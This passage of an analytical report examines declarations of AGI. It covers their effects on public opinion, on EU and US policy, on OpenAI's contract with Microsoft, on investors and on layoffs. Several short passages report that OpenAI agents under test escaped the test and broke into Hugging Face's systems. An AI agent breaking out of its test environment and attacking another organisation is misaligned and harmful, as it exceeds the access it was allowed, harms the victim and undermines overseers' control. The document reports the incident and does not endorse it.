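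Forrester makes a practical case for keeping the label. It asks managers to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model" and see whether their next planning meeting changes. It might, but managers could plan better if they knew exactly which tasks Astra could do. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", but an arbitrary line can still be useful. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although hardly anyone changes much overnight, and this works because everyone in the country uses the same age. There is no such general agreement on AGI, but Marcus and Brundage have agreed on a line despite disagreeing about almost everything else in the debate, and their judges can rule on which of them was wrong in just over a year.

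## Public opinion and government policy

Officials have to write budgets, laws and emergency plans before it is settled whether AGI has arrived, so they rely on what they expect AI to do. A declaration of AGI may change those expectations whether or not it is true. Sociologists have studied this effect of claims about future technology since the early 1990s.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

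Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that promises about technology turn into requirements. For example, an engineer might promise a cheaper way to purify water. Once a ministry pays for the research, the engineer owes it results. Rival firms and countries notice the funding and start their own programmes to avoid falling behind. Eventually supporters no longer need to argue for the technology, and managers who ignore it have to explain why.

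Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip saw this happen in the field of membranes that filter liquids and gases. People in the field kept asking what Shell was planning and how far the Californians had got, and they treated each other's efforts as proof that the promise was real. One of them said that membranes must matter because somebody from a university was writing their history.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle. A vague promise leads to a funded project with specific goals, and the gap between the promise and the technology sometimes narrows over several rounds. Expectations can also collapse suddenly and then grow again with almost the same content, which fairly describes AI since Simon and Newell. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) brought this research together in *The sociology of expectations in science and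 technology*. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), they hold that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

A performative expectation is a belief about the future that changes what people do and so affects whether it comes true. The forecast of an eclipse isn't performative, because nothing people do on hearing it can move the moon. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling became performative when chipmakers planned their research to keep pace with it. Hype is exaggeration beyond the evidence, and a claim can be both performative and hype. Suppose belief in a research programme brings it money, so that

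chance of success = 0.2 + 0.3b

where b is the probability that funders give to success. A salesman who persuades them that b is 50% raises the real chance from 20% to 35%. He has nearly doubled the odds and still exaggerated them. A forecaster who allowed for the effect of her own forecast would say about 29%, the only figure that comes out true once people believe it.

Big promises can also hold a technology back. *Dual dynamics of promises, and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies* reports that open-ended promises about nanotechnology influenced policy debates, while firms were reluctant to invest because nobody had specified what customers would want. A ministry that expects AGI next year might similarly delay buying or regulating this year's systems.

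A declaration that AGI already exists can raise expectations of the next model. If enough people repeat it, the meaning of "AGI" can also change until Astra qualifies. Unlike a forecast, though, the declaration can't help bring about the abilities it claims, since Astra had the same abilities before and after Brockman spoke.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about AGI make it seem inevitable by presenting speculation as fact, and that this narrows political debate and makes resistance look futile. This seems partly right, but people can believe that powerful AI is close and still want to slow it down, as OpenAI's chief scientist did in September.

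### What the public thinks

Pollsters rarely ask whether AGI exists, presumably because many respondents wouldn't know the term. YouGov asked one of the closest questions in *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a survey of 1,110 US adult citizens conducted from 16 to 20 July 2026. Asked whether AI currently thinks better or worse than the average person, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. This means 58% thought AI was at least the average person's equal seven weeks before the Astra launch.

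Respondents ranked AI above the average college professor by one percentage point and above the average computer programmer by two, well within the poll's four-point margin of error. If software demonstrations had greatly impressed the public, the lead over programmers would probably be bigger. The answers also depend on how people feel about whoever they are comparing with AI. Fifty-two percent of respondents rated AI a better thinker than Donald Trump and 51% rated it better than Joe Biden, and supporters of each party judged the other side more harshly.

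*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a US survey that asked about AGI by name and drew 3,500 responses over one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023 respondents guessed that the first AGI was two years away, and that human-level AI and superintelligence were both five years away. That guess put AGI in 2025, a year before Brockman's declaration. Researchers generally use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that the public took AGI to be something less than human-level AI. Also in 2023, 20% of respondents said that AI was already sentient (able to have feelings or experiences), which is a separate question from what it can do.

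*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports on a Swedish survey that described artificial general intelligence without using the term. Most respondents thought AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and only 12% expected this within ten years. Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, but the question also set a much higher standard, since "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing. Many people have probably not settled on a view. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, only half had thought about the technology's long-term effects with any frequency. In October 2025, most of the 1,770 Americans in a Yahoo and YouGov poll expected AI to surpass ordinary people, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will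 destroy humanity one day*.

Pollsters can measure whether a declaration changed public opinion only if they ask the same question before and after it. Our World in Data says that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. One exception is a question that YouGov has asked about 1,000 US adults roughly twice a year since January 2021. According to Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026), respondents choose between statements such as "Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans" and others that put this in the future or rule it out. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is more intelligent than people could easily disagree that most robots are, because most robots do jobs such as welding car doors or vacuuming floors.

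Two other surveys have repeated their questions about AI more recently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 US adults in late winter and 1,320 in the summer. The first round happened to end three days before Huang's podcast declaration in March. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares answers from late 2024 with answers from August 2026.

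| Survey | Rounds | Declaration in between | Also in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov's robot question | January and June 2023 | Bubeck and colleagues on "sparks" of AGI | Release of GPT-4 |
| YouGov's robot question | January and June 2025 | Cowen on o3 | Release of o3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March and June–July 2026 | Huang on the Fridman podcast | METR's 16-hour reading for Claude Mythos Preview |
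| Rutgers | Late 2024 and August 2026 | Cowen, Chen and colleagues, Huang | A new US president; the Hugging Face breach |

None of these surveys can show that a declaration had an effect. Bubeck and colleagues published their paper about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, so anyone who changed their mind by June 2023 might have done so because they read about the paper or because they used the model. The next surveys to ask the robot question will have the same problem with Astra. An experiment could separate the two causes, but nobody seems to have run one. It would randomly assign people to read either Brockman's statement or a plain account of what Astra did, then ask them all whether AGI exists.

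Surveys put some limits on how large the effects could have been. Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed around 46% through nearly two years of declarations, while Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. On this question, party mattered much more than anything the AI companies announced. Gallup reports that attitudes towards AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, though people can like AI less while believing more of what executives say about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and that a growing number saw more harm than good in it.

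### Von der Leyen's "next year"

In a speech on the EU budget on 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Her statement was a forecast rather than a declaration of AGI, but it was based on other people's statements about AGI, which campaigners later traced.

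The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom of information request for the evidence, and The National (2025) reports that the Commission eventually provided the sources and quotations. They came from Huang, Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' remarks as marketing. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter.

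The signatories also wanted the Commission to test companies' marketing claims and seek impartial evidence, RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports. They feared that such talk would make it harder for Commission staff to judge AI vendors' claims just when the Commission had to regulate those vendors. More than 200 academics had signed by the time L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle big tech* (2025) covered the letter four days later. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that they also worried the Commission would lose credibility as a regulator.

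They were right about the evidence. *When Will AI Transform Society?* summarises a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The second date is close to von der Leyen's "around 2050", so she may have compared an old estimate, like those researchers give, with a new one from executives. If so, part of the 24-year jump came from the change of source. Some of the change was real, though, because the researchers' 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in a 2022 survey.

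The executives had been more careful. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2024 Huang gave AI about five years to pass any test people could set it, which points to 2029. If the Commission had these statements in mind, von der Leyen's speechwriters used the earliest date and left out the uncertainty. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* distinguishes formal foresight, in which organisations study possible futures methodically, from the informal expectations that circulate all the time. The Commission has its own scientific service and publishes yearly foresight reports, but for this sentence it relied on informal expectations.

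The criticism that the claim was "inaccurate" has held up less well than the criticism that it was "unscientific". "Approach human reasoning" is a loose phrase, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 arguably fit it, though they came too late to be evidence for a claim made in 2025. The signatories also complained that the executives offered no "formal proof", which was unreasonable because nobody can formally prove a forecast about AI.

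It is harder to show that the sentence affected policy. In the longer extract quoted by Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, von der Leyen used AI as an example of how little anyone can know about the end of the next budget cycle, and concluded that the budget "will need to respond fast". EU budgets run for seven years, and the argument for a flexible one depends only on uncertainty about technology. It would be equally strong if AGI were 20 years away.

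Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point to the more substantial AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in ability. The plan proposes up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If the EU builds them partly because it expects AGI, and researchers use them to make better AI, the expectation will have helped fulfil itself. But the Commission published the plan in April 2025, a month before the speech, so the speech can't have caused it. The EU also had ordinary reasons to want more computing power, since its companies and researchers were already using AI and depended heavily on American suppliers.

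The Lifeboat Foundation, which is concerned with risks from new technology, called the claim remarkable coming from the EU's highest-ranking official, and took it as a sign that the range of ideas about AI that politicians treat as respectable had shifted significantly. Readers could now cite the president of the Commission for a forecast that she had taken from three chief executives. That would repeat the mistake of the membrane researchers who treated Van Lente's history of their field as a reason to believe in it.

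### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its yearly recommendations. It asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of the definition describes human-level AI and the second describes superintelligence, so Congress couldn't have used it to tell when the program had reached its goal.

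The commissioners did not need a declaration of AGI to make their argument. They could point to real progress, since OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, two months before. Fear that China might reach AGI first plays the same role in their argument as Shell's plans did among the membrane researchers. Van Lente's thesis used the worldwide race for high-definition television as an example, and that race has an awkward lesson for governments. Every competitor was right that the others were racing, but Japan and Europe still picked the wrong technology. Both backed systems that were at least partly analogue, while the Americans moved to a digital one, and the European Community gave up on its own system in 1993.

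Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American crash programme would alarm China and invite sabotage or a dangerous escalation. If they are right, expecting a race could cause one. The closest thing to a crash programme that followed was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but its goal is to speed up scientific research with AI, whereas Congress's advisers had wanted a programme to build AGI.

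### From a breach to "super intelligence"

By September 2026 governments had a security incident to respond to as well as claims of AGI. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR later found that about 700 of them took part. In the week of the Astra launch, Altman told a G20 meeting of technology ministers that OpenAI wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* reports that he also called for caution, and that he preferred to base the call on rapid progress and on models that were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" rather than on the Hugging Face breach. This may be the better argument, but it is also more comfortable for Altman, since his company's agents carried out the breach.

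Brockman's declaration the same week had no legal effect in the US or the EU, because their rules on government review of models don't depend on whether anybody calls a model AGI. According to The Next Web, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give US agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before release but doesn't require them to. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the order covers. In the EU, the Commission gained the power on 2 August to evaluate a model if its documentation is inadequate or a scientific panel raises an alert.

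In August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release over a specific ability, the one covered by the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches that threshold when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

When governments adopted a term from the AI companies, they chose "super intelligence", a grander one than AGI. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term. Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the term, Reuters reported, but a Chinese statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of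 six technology companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

A government can put "super intelligence" in a title without claiming that it exists. The terms of the two agreements fit the breach better than they fit Brockman's announcement. Outside auditors and a way to report incidents make sense after one company's agents have attacked another company, even if everyone agrees that Astra isn't AGI. The name more probably came from the way executives talk. This is an inference from the contents, and the timing can't confirm it, because the breach, Altman's warnings, the Astra launch and an essay by Amodei calling for a slower pace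 all came within about ten weeks. The two governments could agree to talk about AI incidents without agreeing on what to call the AI, since China chose a different name.

### False alarms and unpreparedness

Critics of premature declarations worry that people will stop listening. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) discusses how failed expectations have damaged the credibility of promoters of new technologies. AI researchers have experienced this. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and most of the country's AI research soon lost its funding.

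Research on weather warnings gives mixed support to the worry that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996, found that an unnecessary evacuation order had little effect on whether people left the next time. In both cases people learned within a day or two that the alarm had been false. Declarations of AGI are different because there is no agreed point at which they are shown to be false. Huang could announce AGI in March and again in September without having to retract the first announcement, so the public may never count it as a false alarm.

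Officials who learn to ignore declarations of AGI may be unprepared when one is true. A government can take precautions without believing the claim. If a plan costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a real emergency, it is worth having when the chance of the emergency is above 0.1%. The same reasoning gives much less support to a Manhattan Project for AGI, which would cost vastly more and might provoke the rival it was meant to beat. Officials also need some evidence about the odds, because otherwise they could justify any plan by imagining a large enough disaster.

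There is little sign so far that declarations have made people dismiss AI. In July 2026, most Americans thought AI reasoned at least as well as the average person, and two months later the White House was putting "super intelligence" on official documents. Unpreparedness has done more visible damage. In their letter, the scientists asked for careful evaluation as well as a retraction, but someone who took from it only that AI was nowhere near human reasoning would have had no reason to expect what happened to Hugging Face eight months later.

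But taking AGI seriously does not guarantee being ready for it. OpenAI had made AGI its mission from the start, and probably few organisations had employed more people who expected it soon. Its agents still got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

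## Contracts and investors

Declaring AGI usually doesn't change anyone's legal rights. OpenAI was an exception until April 2026, because its partnership with Microsoft contained a term commonly called the AGI clause. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose some of what it had paid for. The companies didn't publish the full contract, so outsiders know the clause mainly from company announcements and from journalists who saw documents or spoke to insiders.

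### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power. Building a product to pay for it would have changed OpenAI's focus, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (OpenAI 2019). Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This is much more demanding than the standard he gave in the spring of 2026, an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

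OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat reports that the board had six members, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover any system they judged to be AGI. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing the technology. The aim was reasonable, but the clause also let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights ended.

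Microsoft had two reasons to accept the clause. The Information reports that its executives had few reservations in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse. The two accounts are compatible, since it is easier to accept a bad term if you don't expect it to apply.

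### The $100 billion test

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test. According to The Information's report, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion. Landymore puts the figure at roughly $92 billion and says the contract called this "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

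When OpenAI could claim AGI depends on the meaning of "ability". Heise online reports that a model had to generate the $100 billion. OpenAI was expected to lose around $5 billion in 2024 and did not forecast an annual profit until 2029, so AGI would have been many years away however clever the models became. Landymore writes that the systems only had to be judged capable of earning the money. On that reading, OpenAI could have argued that it had AGI while it was still losing billions, because a forecast of profits would have been enough.

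The profit test is a poor definition of intelligence, because a mediocre system with no competitors could earn $100 billion while a brilliant one given away for free would earn nothing. It makes more sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped the profits its early investors could receive, and on the stricter reading, the test kept the clause from taking effect until the systems had earned enough to pay those investors in full.

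Journalists' accounts also differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. Landymore reports that it would have lost access to OpenAI's future products. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If the source was right, Microsoft mainly risked losing its exclusive position, which would still have been worth a great deal.

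### A coding agent as leverage

By the middle of 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft could each hurt the other. OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's approval, without which it could lose $20 billion in funding. Microsoft wouldn't agree unless the new contract guaranteed it access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

OpenAI executives discussed increasing the pressure by declaring AGI with the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. This would have been the most consequential declaration to follow a software demonstration, since it could have ended some of Microsoft's rights. It would also have been easy to challenge, because the Charter requires a system to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, and programming is only one occupation.

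OpenAI never made that declaration, but it still benefited from the possibility that it might. Microsoft could have sued over it, but a long case about the meaning of "AGI" would have left both companies unsure who was allowed to sell what. Microsoft therefore had reason to make concessions to avoid the case, even if it expected to win.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in February 2025 that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". The objection is fair and would apply to many of the declarations since, but Nadella wasn't neutral, because Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration. OpenAI was also playing down the idea that AGI would arrive at a single moment. In a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, it described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", though the contract still required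 someone to decide which point that was.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

OpenAI and Microsoft reached an agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model, so Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, counts the panel as a win for Microsoft. OpenAI got its new corporate structure and the investor funding that depended on it.

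If the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. That share was 20%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), citing CNBC. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

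A verified declaration would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. Microsoft would have lost that $2 billion, but because it owned about 27% of OpenAI, it would have recovered roughly $0.54 billion through the higher value of its shares. Ignoring tax, its net loss would have been about $1.46 billion, which OpenAI's other owners would have gained.

On 27 February 2026, the companies issued a joint statement to reassure people about OpenAI's new deal with Amazon. They confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). By then, Sequoia Capital's essay and the *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues had both declared that AGI was here. Neither affected the contract, because only OpenAI could start the process.

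Two months later, a new agreement made the process irrelevant. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would go on paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to an overall limit, and that these payments were now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in force, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) more cautiously calls OpenAI's phrase "an apparent reference" to it. Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing that the contractual trigger no longer existed.

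| Terms | Who could decide | What OpenAI would gain from AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI; its nonprofit board, by its later account | Control of the AGI system | Any licence to that system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, with a profit test | Freedom to sell through other cloud companies | Exclusive rights, and perhaps access to new products |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if a panel agreed | An end to exclusivity and to the 20% payments | The payments, exclusivity and research methods |
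| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing under the contract | Nothing under the contract |

OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying Microsoft early, but it gained a cap on its payments and the right to sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue in return. The money Microsoft received also no longer depended on a panel's judgement about AGI.

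Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, quotes the analyst David Berry, who thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. But OpenAI still accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Microsoft therefore had a strong interest in OpenAI being able to pay its bills, whether or not anyone called its models AGI.

### What the dates can't prove

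Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the April agreement and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era. As the newsletter acknowledges, this sequence doesn't establish a motive, so it doesn't show that OpenAI waited until the word had no legal consequences.

The timing of Brockman's remark has several possible explanations. As OpenAI's president, he may have felt free to speak because his remarks could no longer start a dispute with Microsoft. He may have wanted publicity before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Or he may have used Astra and been impressed. All three could be true, and none would settle whether Astra is AGI.

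The simplest financial explanation, that OpenAI would declare AGI whenever it stood to gain financially, also fits the order of events poorly. OpenAI had a stronger reason to do so in 2025, when a declaration might have freed it from some of Microsoft's rights. But a declaration then could also have led to a lawsuit and ruined the restructuring. Because the clause gave OpenAI reasons both to declare AGI and to keep quiet, neither its earlier silence nor Brockman's later statement is much evidence of what its executives believed.

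A formal declaration of AGI under the October 2025 terms would have been some evidence that OpenAI thought its case was strong, because the company would have had to defend it before experts, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. A rejection would also have been embarrassing. Brockman's remark was less informative, because by September 2026 he could say he thought they had reached AGI without having to persuade anybody.

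### Amazon's secret milestone

In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion would follow when certain conditions were met. GeekWire found two events in Amazon's regulatory filings that would require Amazon to pay. One was an initial public offering. The other was a milestone that would give Amazon five business days to buy the remaining shares, but the milestone's definition is redacted in the filing.

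The Verge and others guessed that the milestone was AGI. Altman seemed to deny it, telling CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But his statement could be true even if the guess was right, because the suspected Amazon condition would have started a payment at AGI, whereas the Microsoft deal would have stopped some.

Amazon then paid without waiting for the conditions to be met. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and another $21.3 billion by the end of July. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain its decision, though the filings allowed it to buy the shares at any time. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek report based on the Financial Times, says that neither condition had been met, but it describes the second as the launch of an innovative product instead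 of AGI.

Nobody outside the deal can therefore treat the payment as a sign that Amazon thought OpenAI had AGI. The last of the money also arrived about a month before the Astra launch, so Brockman's statement could not have triggered any of it, even if the secret milestone was AGI.

### Reading share prices

Investors in public companies also react to news about AI, and commentators sometimes treat their reactions as a verdict on that news. A share price is roughly what buyers will pay now for a company's expected future profits. Nolan reports that Microsoft's shares rose 2% when it and OpenAI announced their October 2025 agreement, taking the company's value past $4 trillion. The rise was therefore worth about $80 billion.

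The price reflected several pieces of news at once, so it doesn't show the value of the expert panel alone. On the same day, investors learned about Microsoft's 27% stake, its rights through 2032 and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. Microsoft was also due to publish its quarterly results the next day.

The share-price falls of February 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. In January Anthropic released Cowork, which lets non-programmers hand office work to Claude, and at the end of the month it added plug-ins for particular jobs, including contract review. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16%, and those in the online legal service LegalZoom fell about 20%. The plug-ins were mostly instructions and connections to other software, so Anthropic had not demonstrated a more intelligent model. Investors were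 also already nervous. Microsoft's shares had fallen about 10% in one day the week before, after its quarterly results.

IBM's shares fell about 13% on 23 February, their worst day in more than 25 years, after Anthropic published a post claiming that its coding agent could do much of the slow analysis needed to modernise programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. Many banks still run COBOL on IBM mainframes. The post explained an approach but didn't report an independent test on a bank's system. IBM had been selling an AI tool for translating COBOL since 2023, so the idea can't have been a complete surprise. Other shares also fell that day, amid worries about new tariffs and a widely shared essay that imagined AI causing an economic crisis by 2028.

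To see how little a fall reveals, suppose investors fear that a new product will do a company serious harm. Then, roughly,

fall in price = rise in the probability of harm × share of value lost if it happens

A 13% fall in IBM's share price could mean that investors now think the company is 26 percentage points more likely to lose half its value, or 65 points more likely to lose a fifth. Some sellers may have believed neither, since a trader who expects other people to panic can profit by selling first.

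Neither calculation involves AGI. An AI that was excellent at COBOL and useless at everything else would threaten the same part of IBM's business. On 24 February, Anthropic presented several software companies as partners, and Thomson Reuters was among the companies whose shares rose, although Claude was no less capable than at the start of the month. Investors were apparently asking whether Anthropic would compete with Thomson Reuters or supply it, a sensible business question that has little to do with general intelligence.

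Investors who expected AGI would probably trade in more than software shares. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that their expectations would show up in long-term interest rates, after allowing for inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. If enough people believed that either was close, interest rates would have to rise to attract savings. This test doesn't require guessing which companies would win. But government borrowing and central banks also move interest rates, so a rise wouldn't prove that investors expected AGI.

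The calm reaction to Huang's declaration in September is just as ambiguous. Investors may have thought he was wrong, or they may have agreed but already factored that into Nvidia's share price. They may also have thought the label made no difference to how many chips Nvidia would sell, a view that requires no opinion about AGI.

### Speakers with shares to sell

Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion by March 2026, and in June the company confirmed that it had confidentially filed for a share offering. If a declaration of AGI raised that valuation by 1%, the company would be worth $8.5 billion more. A higher share price lets OpenAI raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake, which benefits existing shareholders, including employees. Any extra money raised could also help pay for the next model, so declaring AGI could help bring it about.

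Huang had a similar interest. Nvidia contributed $30 billion to OpenAI's February funding round, according to GeekWire, so when he declared AGI, he was praising a company that Nvidia both supplied and had invested in. Sequoia Capital had also invested in some of the companies whose products it cited as evidence of AGI.

A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to prefer vague claims. American courts generally treat vague optimism as "puffery", which a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on, while a specific false statement can lead to a lawsuit. If OpenAI told investors that Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work, investors could demand evidence, and the missing GDPval score would matter. A claim about a "spiritual concept" would be much harder to challenge in court. This doesn't show that Brockman chose his words for legal reasons, and he had been calling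 AGI fuzzy for other reasons too.

A financial interest in a declaration doesn't make it false. People often have such an interest because they already believed the claim. If Huang was convinced that OpenAI would build AGI, investing $30 billion in it was the obvious choice. Dismissing every investor's view would also mean ignoring most of the people who have used the models longest.

A financial interest in declaring AGI makes the declaration weaker evidence, just as a program is weak evidence of generality if a narrow system could have written it. If an executive would announce AGI whether or not the company had it, the announcement should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate that the company has it. Lowering the estimate would be like treating a sales pitch as proof that the product doesn't work.

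Doubters' financial interests deserve the same scrutiny. Nadella had billions of dollars at stake when he called self-declared milestones nonsensical, and OpenAI had an equally large stake in the opposite view. Readers can discount both opinions and still consider Nadella's argument that a company shouldn't judge its own achievements. The expert panel addressed that objection, but the companies dropped it before it had judged any models.

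## Employers, programmers and students

An employer who dismisses an engineer, or a student who picks nursing over computer science, usually has to live with the decision for years, while an investor who sells a share after reading about AI can buy it back the next morning. Employers and students may base their decisions on what coding systems have already done at work, or on what they expect the systems to do later.

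### Jobs cut in advance

In December 2025 Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan of the Return on AI Institute surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide about AI and staffing. They published the results in Harvard Business Review the next month. According to the newsletter post *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21% had made large ones. A further 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put into use.

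These executives were describing their own motives, and some of the 60% might have cut the same jobs anyway. A company with falling sales can look modern instead of weak by attributing its job cuts to AI. The newsletter includes the suggestion that AI is also politically safer to blame than President Trump's tariffs, and Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* raises a similar suspicion.

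Other surveys found much lower figures. In a KPMG survey of chief executives of large American companies, 9% intended to cut jobs in 2026 because of AI, while 55% expected to hire more people because of it, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). Goldman Sachs surveyed its bankers about their clients in October 2025 and found that 11% of the companies were linking layoffs to AI, as were 31% of those in technology, media and communications, according to Fortune (2025).

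Part of the disagreement comes from counting companies instead of jobs, since a firm that cuts five jobs counts the same as one that cuts 5,000. In a survey of chief financial officers that Fortune (2026) covered in March, 44% planned some AI-related job cuts, but the cuts came to about 0.4% of jobs. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found little evidence in 603 responses from financial executives that firms had experienced or expected job losses from AI in the near term. Both findings could be right if many firms are each cutting a small number of jobs.

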